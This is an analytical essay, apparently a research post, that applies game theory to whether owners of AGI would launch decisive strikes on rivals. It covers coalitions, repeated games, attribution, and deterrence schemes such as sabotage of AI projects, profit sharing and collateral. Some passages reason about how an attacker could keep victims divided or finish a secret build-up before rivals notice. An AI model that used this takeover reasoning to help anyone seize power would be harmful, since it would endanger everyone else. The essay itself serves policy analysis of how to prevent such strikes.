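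Raising the cost of an attack can make an attack more likely. When the cost is just below 0.25, the victims resist together and deter every attacker. Just above 0.25, the chance of an attack jumps from zero to about 94%, and the chance that the attacker goes on to the second victim jumps to 56%.

But united resistance is also an equilibrium above 0.25, provided that the bystander would see any attack as a threat to itself. The jump occurs because Che and colleagues assume that the victims stay divided whenever division is stable. They also find the jump when the victims randomise their responses, because joint resistance is then very unlikely just above 0.25. Neither result shows that victims who had already settled on resisting together would stop.

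Treaties can make it easier or harder for an attacker to divide the other players. Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2. Then φ is 0.67, and joint resistance deters every attacker. Now suppose the attacker and the bystander sign a non-aggression treaty, and either would lose 0.1 by breaking it. A later attack on the bystander would then lower the attacker's payoff by 0.3, so φ falls to 0.51 and the bystander stays out. In the model, the chance of an attack on the first victim rises from zero to 96%, and the chance that the attacker then breaks the treaty and attacks the bystander too rises from zero to 49%.

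A collective-defence treaty has the opposite effect because it penalises a bystander who refuses to help. When an attack costs 0.5, a penalty above about 27% of the loss from conquest is enough to make the bystander help, even though it still thinks it will probably be left alone.

With more than two potential victims, a bystander may also expect others to help if it is attacked later. Che and colleagues show that this can make it less willing to help the first victim. In their main model only two victims can resist together, but they also give an example in which all three can and the second still waits. They illustrate the idea with Ukraine, which was outside NATO while many of its neighbours were inside, though they do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the Russian invasion. Extra players therefore do not necessarily join the coalition against the first attack, since some may save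 their help for later or count on receiving it.

Herd's aggressor wants to remove every rival, so bystanders who understood his purpose would expect to be next. In the model, the attacker finds it harder to keep the two victims divided when his gains from them are closely linked. An AGI owner might therefore try to make his first attack look like a local matter, perhaps by claiming to stop dangerous research at one laboratory. The bystander in the model also has time to watch the first victim and then join, which a fast attack might not allow.

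### Leaving the work to others

Players who know they are in danger can still protect themselves badly if each acts alone. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad, 2024) models players who may become the targets of raids and can strike first to neutralise some of the raiders. Konrad finds that the number of remaining raids depends heavily on the order in which the threatened players act, and is lowest when they act in order from the least attractive target to the most attractive.

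Order can matter. Suppose two raiders threaten a rich town and a poor one. The first raider always attacks the rich town, and the second attacks the poor one. Each town can remove one raider, and would lose less by doing so than by being raided.

If the rich town decides first, removing a raider does not protect it, because the poor town would then be safe and do nothing, and the remaining raider would still attack the rich town. So the rich town waits, the poor town removes one raider to save itself, and the other raider attacks the rich town. If the poor town decides first, it removes a raider because the rich town would not act against two raiders. The rich town can then save itself by removing the other raider, and neither town is raided.

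The most advanced AGI owner might be both the most attractive target and the first able to act, which is the wrong order in this example. A pre-emptive attack is also a first strike in the strike game, so bystanders might not know whether they were watching self-defence or the start of a conquest.

Punishing an aggressor after an attack also protects everyone who remains, including those who contribute nothing. This makes it a public good, and each bystander would rather let another pay for it. The volunteer's dilemma describes the simplest case, in which one volunteer is enough. Suppose a response costs a volunteer k and is worth g to each of n bystanders, with k less than g. If they cannot coordinate and all use the same mixed strategy, each stays out with probability (k/g)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody responds with probability

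(k/g)^(n/(n−1)).

If k is a fifth of g, each of two bystanders responds with probability 80%, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With nine bystanders, each responds with probability 18%, and the chance that nobody does rises to 16%. That chance approaches 20% as more bystanders join. Free-riding therefore grows with the group, but the coalition still has value because someone responds more than 80% of the time.

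Whether this deters an attack depends on the stakes. Suppose the aggressor gets 10 from peace, 15 from attacking if nobody responds, and nothing if somebody does. When k is a fifth of g, he expects at most 3 from attacking, however many bystanders there are. When k is four fifths of g, he expects 9.6 with two bystanders and 10.7 with three, so adding the third makes attacking better than peace.

These figures assume that the bystanders choose separately. They could instead agree in advance who will respond, and share the burden. A bystander with a particularly large stake might also act alone, like the exceptional member of a large group in Olson's theory. If an effective response needs several participants, each must also trust the others to join. Punishment over repeated rounds can change these incentives, but only if bystanders can identify the attacker.

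### Rivals nobody has seen

All these models assume that the players know who the other players are. The dark forest argument, named after Cixin Liu's 2008 novel, concerns civilisations that may not know this. It holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike at once, because it cannot safely wait to learn whether the other is hostile. But another civilisation that the attacker has not detected may see the strike.

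*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of this decision and divides the models into three classes. The first has no unseen players. In the second, unseen players may attack, but not in response to what the deciding player does. In the third, they may respond to it. Ten of the sixteen treatments fall entirely into the first class, including a two-player model by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis in which fear can lead to war. The other six consider unseen players, though some do so only in simulations or informal arguments. For example, Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker must take into account witnesses it has not detected.

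Dam examines how likely interference by unseen players must be before the case for striking a known rival becomes unreliable. Suppose a game has three periods, and a player that wants only to survive as long as possible knows that a nearby rival will attack in the second and third. The player has a 90% chance of surviving any period in which nobody attacks it. Its strike has a 90% chance of disabling the rival, and each of the rival's attacks has a 99% chance of succeeding.

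If nobody else acts, a player that strikes is still in the game at the start of 2.63 of the three periods on average, compared with 1.91 for a player that neither strikes nor cooperates. Striking therefore adds about 0.72 of a period.

Now suppose there are unseen players who will eliminate the rival before it attacks. They will also help the player if it has held back, but attack it if it has struck. In the worst case for striking, holding back gains the player almost 0.9 of a period. If that case has probability w and otherwise nobody else acts, striking is better when

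(1 − w) × 0.722 > w × 0.9,

which means that w must be below about 0.445. This threshold is below one half because striking gains the player less when no unseen player acts than it could cost the player when one does. Dam proves that the same is true of every course of action in the model, so long as an unseen player may be near enough to respond quickly and the player has not observed that one of the courses it is comparing would destroy it.

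The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later periods and to 0.039 with two hundred. Over a long time, help from unseen players could affect the player's survival far more than disabling one rival would. If the player can rule out help, the thresholds for all three lengths are between 0.47 and 0.48. They can rise above one half if the player can also assume that no unseen player is near enough to respond soon.

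A player that gives interference a probability above 0.445 need not hold back, because it may have good reason to think that unseen players would ignore its strike or would attack it whatever it did. Dam's result is that above this threshold, some beliefs about those players favour a choice other than striking, so facts about the known rival cannot alone settle whether to strike. An argument for holding back that considers only the known rival is open to the same objection.

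The presence of unseen players can even make a strike worthwhile. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker, whose attacks succeed 10% of the time. A strong attacker, whose attacks succeed 99% of the time, already knows where the striker is. Because the weak attacker will go first and might succeed, the strong one expects to gain more by using its only attack on someone else. The striker can then expect to still be in the game at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

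An AGI owner might similarly worry that a government or company had a secret project able to respond to his strike. But Dam's preprint is about players seeking to survive in general, not AI developers, and its thresholds are based only on how long a player survives. The owner Herd describes also wants to win, so the size of the prize would affect how much risk from unseen rivals he accepted.

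## Can repetition and reputation restore cooperation?

A reader of Herd's post rejected the one-shot label, arguing that almost all real games are iterated. Repetition can support cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because players can punish defection in later rounds, but a decisive strike leaves nobody able to punish.

### Repetition in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players expect to play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, a lone defector gets T, mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each P. Each player values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d is the discount factor. The mathematics is much the same if d is instead the chance that the game continues after each round, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

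One way to support cooperation is a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls it "Massive Retaliatory Strike". Against this strategy, constant cooperation is worth R/(1 − d). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if

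d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is one half. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting. With a discount factor of 0.3, the player gets 4.3 by cooperating and 5.4 by defecting, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter defection.

Milder punishments can also work. Tit for Tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. But it came fourteenth of fifty in a close replication 25 years later.

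The general result, called the folk theorem, is roughly that if players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the lowest one the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) brings together several versions. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

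### Repetition when a strike is decisive

After a decisive strike, the victims have nothing left to retaliate with, so they cannot carry out a threat to punish the striker for ever. If nobody else is going to strike, the discount factor makes no difference either, because peace and victory both last for ever. The choice then depends on which is worth more per period, as in the one-shot game.

Repetition starts to matter when there is some danger from others, because the value of holding then depends on how long peace will last. Suppose peace pays 1 per period and victory 0.6 per period for ever, and each rival has a 0.001 chance of striking in any period. A player who holds gets 1 now and remains in the game only if no rival strikes. Holding is then worth

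1/(1 − d × 0.999^(N−1)).

In this example, a player who strikes is sure to win, so striking is worth 0.6/(1 − d). The situation is the same in every period, so a player who would gain by striking later would gain more by striking now.

| Discount factor | Holding, 2 players | Holding, 10 players | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 53 | 60 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 100 | 600 |

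In a ten-player game, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 should hold, while a more patient player with a discount factor of 0.99 should strike. The patient player strikes because victory lasts for ever, while peace with nine rivals has only a 41% chance of lasting a hundred periods. An impatient player cares little about what happens that far ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, a player should hold in games of up to seven players and strike in larger ones. At 0.999, it should strike even with only one rival. If its own strike is certain to succeed, a sufficiently patient player will attack in response to any constant risk, however small.

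The danger might fade, however. Suppose most rivals will never strike and a few reckless ones eventually will. A very patient player should then hold off on striking if it is more than 60% sure that all its rivals are peaceful. With nine rivals, it must be about 94.5% sure of each.

A long peace also provides evidence about who is reckless. If each player has a 10% chance of being reckless, and a reckless player strikes with probability 5% in any year, twenty peaceful years reduce the chance that a given rival is reckless to about 4%. But the chance of getting through those twenty years without an attack falls from 88% with two players to 52% with ten.

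New players can undo this progress, and Herd expects N to increase. Suppose two owners have a discount factor of 0.99 and face the original 0.001 risk from each rival. They hold, since peace is worth 91 and victory 60. If both learn that eight more owners will be able to strike next period, their choice changes. With ten players, holding would be worth only 53, so all ten would strike at once and each would expect a tenth of 60, or 6. Waiting is therefore worth only about 7 to the two original owners, while striking now is worth 60 if the other waits and 30 if both strike. Expecting more players can thus lead them to attack while there are still only two.

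### Why patience can favour war

Patience can lead to war even when neither side fears a surprise attack. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) models two rivals who can divide a prize in each period but have to keep arming to protect their shares. War destroys part of the prize once, but it also eliminates the loser, so the winner takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer has to pay for arms.

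In their example, the prize is 100 per period and each side spends 30 on arms, so peace leaves each with 20. War destroys 30 in the period when it is fought, and each side has an even chance of winning. If there is no later period, peace is worth 20 and war 5. If the game has a one-half chance of continuing after each period, peace is worth 40 and war 55. If the chance is three quarters, peace is worth 80 and war 155. War is worth more than peace when the chance of continuing is above one third.

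McBride and Skaperdas tested this with 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, who chose between splitting a prize and awarding it by a random draw. Participants chose the draw significantly more often when the game might continue than when it was sure to end after one period. Thirty-nine of them chose it more often at both of the higher chances of continuing than in the one-period game. Either player could force a draw, and forcing it did not improve the odds of winning, so a rush to attack first cannot explain the result.

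In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future has the opposite effect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó also used games that continued at random, with the same chances of continuing, and found that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. The main difference is that Dal Bó's players could punish a defector in the next round, while the loser in the other experiment got nothing from then on and had no further choices.

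Rivals can also spend more on arms when they are more patient. When McBride and Skaperdas let the rivals choose how much to spend, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubled their spending in a case where war destroys half of one period's prize. The higher spending makes a war that would end it even more attractive. Disarmament might also be an equilibrium in some conflicts of this kind, so McBride and Skaperdas do not claim to contradict the folk theorem. But disarmament usually requires a loser who can still punish the winner, or an enforceable agreement on arms.

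*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents an earlier model in which conflict can also become more wasteful as players value the future more. Waste increases with the potential growth of resources and the effectiveness of conflict. Both would be high in Herd's scenario, where an AGI can build factories that build more factories.

More players could strengthen the wish to save on defence. Suppose peace gives each player a payoff of 1 per period before defence, and guarding against each rival reduces that payoff by 0.05. Peace is then worth 0.95 with one rival but only 0.55 with nine. That is less than the 0.6 from victory, so striking becomes dominant even though no one has become more aggressive.

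Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why buying off a player with a strong reason to attack can fail. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory, whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and war destroys a fifth of the territory's value. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 56% of the territory, to either state, and no division can give both that much. An even split would still leave both better off on average than a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. If war destroyed 30%, attacking first would be worth only 49%, and an even split could hold.

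Powell treats deciding to bargain as a shift in power, because it gives the other side the chance to attack first. In this example, a state that holds off can get at most the whole territory for one period and 44% of it afterwards, since the rival would attack rather than accept less than 56%. One period of full ownership matters less to a patient state, and war is certain once the discount factor is above about 0.79.

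Herd's attacker is almost sure to win. If an attacker always wins, war must destroy at least half of what two states are dividing for them to find a division that both prefer to attacking. With ten players, war must destroy at least 90%, because every player could demand almost everything. Power can also shift because a rival grows. In Powell's model of preventive war, if war destroys a fifth of the territory, a patient state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

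### Group size when the victims survive

Many attacks do limited damage. A cyberattack might set a rival developer's work back by a month but leave it able to respond. Repetition can then deter attacks much as it does in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With many players, the main difficulty is telling what each of them has done.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, begin with David Hume's argument that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a group of any size can cooperate if nobody makes mistakes and everybody learns after each round whether anyone defected, even if they learn nothing else.

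Mistakes change this. Suppose each player who means to cooperate has a 1% chance of defecting by accident. A deliberate defection then affects the public signal only if nobody else has defected by accident. The chance of that is 99% with two players, 37% with a hundred, and about 0.004% with a thousand. A player in a very large group can therefore defect knowing that the signal would almost certainly have shown a defection anyway.

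In their general model, cooperation is impossible if

(1 − d)N/C

is large, where C measures how much information the public signal can carry about what individual players did. If the discount factor stays the same, the amount of information needed grows in proportion to the number of players. Random audits are close to the best way of providing it. Suppose cheating on an agreement gains a developer 2, getting caught costs it 10, and inspectors can check one developer per period. The threat of inspection deters up to five developers. To deter fifty, the inspectors would have to check ten per period.

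Collective punishment works much worse in large groups. If everyone is punished when too many things go wrong, each player knows that its own behaviour will rarely determine whether the punishment happens. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation then requires patience that grows exponentially with group size. Threatening to abandon a whole treaty whenever anyone appears to have broken it is a collective punishment. It might restrain three AGI owners, but it would work poorly with a hundred.

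Their main example of targeted punishment is a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. The cartel monitors sales, and it can search a suspected cheat's premises, seize his syrup and eventually take his farm. Producers probably don't obey out of fear that one illegal sale would start a price war.

Evolutionary models support the view that repeated cooperation is harder in larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 work as an example. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much defection to tolerate. If players stop cooperating after a single defection, one mistake can end cooperation, and a mistake is more likely in a larger group. If they tolerate several defections, some players can defect regularly without punishment.

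Mistakes can substantially lower payoffs even with two players. When two Tit for Tat players occasionally make errors, each error can start a long run of retaliation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players average 2.25 per round in a long game, compared with 3 from unbroken cooperation.

Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who will defect whatever the others do. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that cooperation in a large group then depends on whether the others can hurt a defector more than they hurt themselves. If they cannot, committed defectors do better than everyone else, who then have a reason to copy them. In one of the paper's examples, players work for the common good and can also pay one another. The group can sustain cooperation if it can fine those who shirk, but not if it can only reward those who work.

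An agreement among AGI owners could therefore survive a few cheats if the others could cut off the cheats' supply of chips without much harm to themselves. It would be less likely to survive if the only penalty were a war that hurt everybody.

### Who did it?

With two players, the victim of an attack knows who was responsible, but with more it may have to guess. Suppose investigators find a technical trait in an attack that the guilty developer's systems certainly have, and that each innocent developer's systems have with probability 10%. They check one suspect at random and find a match. If there were two suspects, equally likely at first, the chance that they have found the attacker would be 91%. With ten, it would be 53%. A victim that wanted to be 75% sure before retaliating would therefore act on a match if there were up to four suspects, but hesitate if there were five.

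One aggressive player can also make it safer for others to attack. Suppose there are two suspects, and the evidence points to the guilty one 80% of the time. If both are equally likely to attack, a victim who sees evidence against either is 80% sure that suspect is guilty and retaliates. But if one suspect becomes responsible for four out of five attacks, evidence against the other leaves the victim only 50% sure, because it may have misidentified the usual attacker. The less aggressive suspect can then attack with little fear of retaliation.

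Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) studied this effect in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a paper prompted by cyberwarfare. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion and become more aggressive too. Adding a reckless player can therefore weaken deterrence against all the others. Attribution has no such effect in the base strike game, because victims cannot retaliate even if they know for certain who attacked them.

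### What a good record reveals

Players might also learn whom to trust from smaller dealings, such as sharing safety research or respecting limits on computing power. But an owner who intends to strike later has good reason to behave well until then.

Suppose you think a rival is as likely to be trustworthy as not, and you see it behave honestly ten times. If an untrustworthy player would cheat half the time, you can be 99.9% sure that the rival is trustworthy. If an untrustworthy player would cheat only 5% of the time because small gains hardly interest it, you should be only 63% sure. If it would never cheat before its final attack, you should still be only 50% sure. In the one-shot assurance game with ten players, peace worth 10 and victory worth 8, a player had to be about 95% sure that each rival would hold, which is far more than ten honest dealings could justify in the last two cases.

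Hofstadter illustrates the problem with two traders who have exchanged goods honestly for years without meeting. One secretly learns that the other will soon die. If he cares only about his own gain, he should now cheat, because the other will have little or no chance to punish him. Honesty made sense while he expected the trading to continue, so his years of honesty do not show what he will do when it is about to end.

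Repetition may not restore cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Suppose the last round is a strike game in which victory is worth more than peace. Both players will strike in that round, whatever has happened before. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't earn later restraint, so both defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, requires a known end or at least a known limit on the number of rounds, but AGI owners might not know when a decisive strike will become possible.

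The argument also fails if the last round is an assurance game. Suppose two players each get 10 from peace, 8 from victory and 4 if both attack. They could plan to hold in the last round if both have been honest, and to strike if either has cheated. A player who cheats earlier then loses 6 in the last round, which is enough to deter cheating for a gain of 1. But a single mistaken accusation could start a war, and the players would be tempted to forgive a real cheat, since peace would still be better for both.

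Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little uncertainty about the other player can restore a good deal of cooperation, even in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Suppose there is a small chance that your opponent always plays Tit for Tat. If you defect early, you reveal that you are selfish and lose the chance of many cooperative rounds. Even a selfish player therefore has a reason to imitate Tit for Tat, and in a long enough game both players cooperate until fairly near the end.

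Selfish players then stop cooperating when too little of the game remains to make their reputations worth protecting. In Herd's scenario, this happens when an owner becomes able to carry out a decisive strike. If the prize is large, he no longer has a reason to preserve his reputation, since he will not need anyone's trust after he wins. The 1982 result could therefore explain a long period of good relations that ends in an attack.

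An owner gives stronger evidence that he is harmless by holding when he could have attacked and won. But rivals might not know he had the chance, and he might only have been waiting for better odds. Such evidence is more useful in the assurance game, where players attack mainly out of fear. If a player values victory more than peace, learning that a rival is harmless doesn't make striking him less attractive.

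### Is the strike game really one-shot?

Herd's reader was right that the players' relationship is iterated. But the folk theorem also requires that someone can punish a defector afterwards. If AGI lets one player remove everyone who could punish it, the strike is not an ordinary move in a repeated game, even if the players have dealt with each other for years.

If a strike fails, the attacker may still be punished, as in the one-shot game. But patience does not change how reliable a strike must be to be worth attempting if victory, peace and the ruin of a failed attacker would all be permanent and nobody else is going to attack. The reader therefore has a stronger objection in doubting that a strike would be decisive than in pointing to how often the players meet.

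Repetition may help most before the strike, while the attacker is still preparing. Suppose each rival has an independent 1% chance per month of discovering a secret build-up. If the build-up takes two years, a single rival will miss it 79% of the time, but nine rivals will all miss it only 11% of the time, though they would still have to act on what they found. If the build-up takes only two months, all nine will miss it 83% of the time, so the attacker will usually be ready before any rival knows there is a build-up to punish.

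## Which changes to the payoffs would make restraint pay?

Rivals that discover a secret build-up in time still need a way to make it unprofitable. If a strike disables each rival with probability s, a lone striker among N players has an expected payoff of s^(N−1) W, and a player at peace gets v. Raising v, lowering W or lowering s makes restraint more attractive, but changing N can make it more or less attractive.

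### Retaliation after an attack

Second-strike capability lowers s. A player might gain it by hiding copies of its AI, spreading its data centres across several countries, or keeping weapons that an attack on its computers could not disable. If W is 100, v is 40, and any survivor would ruin the attacker, peace between two players is stable only if each has at least a 60% chance of surviving to retaliate. The required chance falls as players join, to 37% with three and about 10% with ten, unless one method of attack works on all of them.

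Tan gives a formula for how large the prize must be to justify a first strike in a nuclear standoff. Suppose preparing the strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 10 and failure lowers it by another 100. An attacker with an even chance of disarming its rival then needs a prize above 120, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs a prize above 1,000. Tan sees no equivalent protection in a race to AGI, because he expects the winner to dominate the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate. A surviving force protects its owner only if it still works against an opponent with much better technology.

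### Sabotage before an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it before it succeeds, so deterrence does not rely on the victim surviving. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The threats escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to attacks on things unrelated to AI. The earlier steps reduce the chance that a build-up ends in a decisive strike, much as a lower s would. The last step also increases what a state loses if its attempt fails.

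Any one rival can carry out the threat to sabotage a bid for victory, so adding rivals strengthens deterrence. Suppose a state values peace at 40, victory at 100 and a sabotaged bid at 20. It should bid if its chance of success is above 25%. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of stopping the bid, the state's chance of success is 50% against one rival, so it should still bid, but only 12.5% against three, which is below the threshold.

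Adding players also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each player has a 2% chance per year of wrongly sabotaging any given rival, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is 4% with two players. With ten players it is 84%, because each has nine possible targets.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set out seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The unwanted action must require a state to cross a red line, which its rivals must be able to monitor and communicate clearly. The rivals must have both the means and the will to respond. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the state being deterred must take losses and gains into account.

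MIRI's main doubts are about the red line. The best-known suggestion is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. By the time it reached full automation, it might be very close to a decisive weapon. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, makes a similar point by contrasting AI with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

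Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Their comparison with cyberattacks is weaker for a gradual process, though, because the automation of research may have no moment as visible as a power grid going down.

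Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI points out that a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To get inspectors in, it might have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on rival AI projects, that security at most developers is lax, and that frontier data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. This answer applies better to a state still trying to build superintelligence than to Herd's attacker, who already has an AGI and could prepare in a hidden factory.

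Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that if a model is damaged, its developers can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI competition, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress on AI.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a related objection, that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the example above, if a sabotaged bid left the state with the same 40 as peace, the state should bid however small its chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage could still push states towards less risky methods and make them spend money on protection instead of research. They also think a state that hardened its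 project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But to deter the bid altogether, rivals must ensure that a failed bid leaves the state worse off than peace, which means escalating towards war.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that states would attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but think any race to superintelligence creates the same danger. They think talks about red lines and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They also say that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. With more players, there could be more such states.

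MAIM also conflicts with second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Exposed projects are easier for rivals to stop but also easier to destroy in a first strike, which raises s. States could leave their AI projects exposed and protect their nuclear forces instead, but this would work only as long as AI could not defeat those forces.

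### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to lower W by making the winner share its gains. In the strike game with W = 15 and v = 10, a winner that must give away a third of the prize keeps 10, the same as it gets from peace. Requiring it to give away more than a third removes the motive of greed, whatever N is.

The fear of being struck first is harder to remove as a motive for attack. A player who expects a rival to strike will hold back only if a loser receives at least as much as the winner keeps, which requires an equal split. The winner must then give away half the prize with two players and 90% with ten, and the losers must survive to receive their shares.

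Tan works out the share for a race to deploy AGI. In the earlier example of his model, the prize was 60, the chance of alignment one half, the development cost 10 and each player's loss from a catastrophe 100. If the follower gets a third of the prize, leader and follower both expect −40, so neither gains by going first. A larger prize would bring the incentive back. Tan therefore derives the share that stops either player deploying first until the expected gain to both together covers the expected loss to both:

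S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance of alignment, D is each player's loss from a catastrophe and I is the development cost. In this example S* is 50/110, or about 45%, and neither player deploys first unless the prize reaches 220. An equal split removes the incentive however large the prize is.

Tan's other remedy is a deposit, which a developer pays before deployment and loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A player's own loss from a catastrophe does not affect its decision to go first, so the deposit has to equal both players' losses combined. Tan finds that it must be 2D, or 200 here. In his formula, however, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned. If it lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as he describes, 100 would be enough in this example.

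The table extends Tan's formulas to more players, assuming that the losers divide their share of the prize equally.

| Players | Share of the prize the winner gives up | Deposit by Tan's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 200 |
| 5 | 77% | 500 |
| 10 | 88% | 1,000 |

Both remedies become more demanding as N grows. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help, mainly against disasters that society could survive.

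A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the money goes to good causes, not to the losing firms. The clause can still make the race safer, because a firm may mind less about losing if part of the winner's profit goes to something it values.

In the race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice*, with μ = 1, enmity between teams of 0.5 and every team's capability public, the risk of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. If every team pledged half the prize to causes that all the teams value four fifths as much as keeping the money, enmity would in effect fall to about 0.28, and the risk would fall to 25% with two teams and 49% with five.

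The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm has to give away its profits while its rivals keep theirs. But this lets any one firm block the clause by refusing to sign, and a refusal becomes more likely as firms are added. According to the report, a winner might also gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money, and in the strike game nobody could make the winner pay.

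### Promising not to use an advantage

A state that expects to take the lead might promise its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy or subjugate them. If they believe the promise, they expect to fare better under peace and have less reason to attack out of fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think a preventive war is particularly plausible when a state will not or cannot make such a promise credibly.

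In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might show restraint. In their model, the leading state sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose war would cost the rival 20 and domination would cost it 100. The rival should fight if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader would then obtain it, and a 60% chance that the leader would then use it. The overall chance is 21.6%, so the rival fights. A promise that lowers only the last figure to 50% cuts the overall chance to 18%, and the rival does not fight. If the rival were certain of the first two, the promise would have to lower the last figure to 20% or less. Patell and Guest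 therefore think restraint is more feasible when rivals are realistically uncertain.

They give two general reasons why such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. And a state's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because overwhelming power changes the current ones.

A state cannot convince its rivals that it will show restraint by making a sacrifice, because an aggressive state would make the same sacrifice. The aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, since it can dominate everyone later. Damage to its reputation would deter it from doing so only if the damage outweighed the gain from domination. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other states might by then be too weak to punish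 the betrayal.

Patell and Guest see more promise in collateral. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could destroy the chips, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. In the strike game, collateral lowers W by the value of the chips. With W = 15 and v = 10, collateral worth more than 5 makes peace an equilibrium for any N. But if victory were worth the whole future, no plausible number of chips would be enough.

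A state could also limit its own weapons, which lowers the s that its rivals face. An "active shield", an idea from Eric Drexler in 1987, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to believe that nobody could fool its sensors and that the state had no large arsenal of unrestricted weapons. A weapon that disables itself outside a fixed area is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

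More familiar measures include stronger congressional control over decisions to go to war, though the legislation would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take comfort in any American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest object that such arguments overlook how a state might deliberately build trust. They do not claim that restraint is the best strategy, and they leave the case where several states make promises to future research. A single leader's promise can reassure any number of rivals, but restraint in the strike game requires a credible promise from every player.

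### Reducing the number of players

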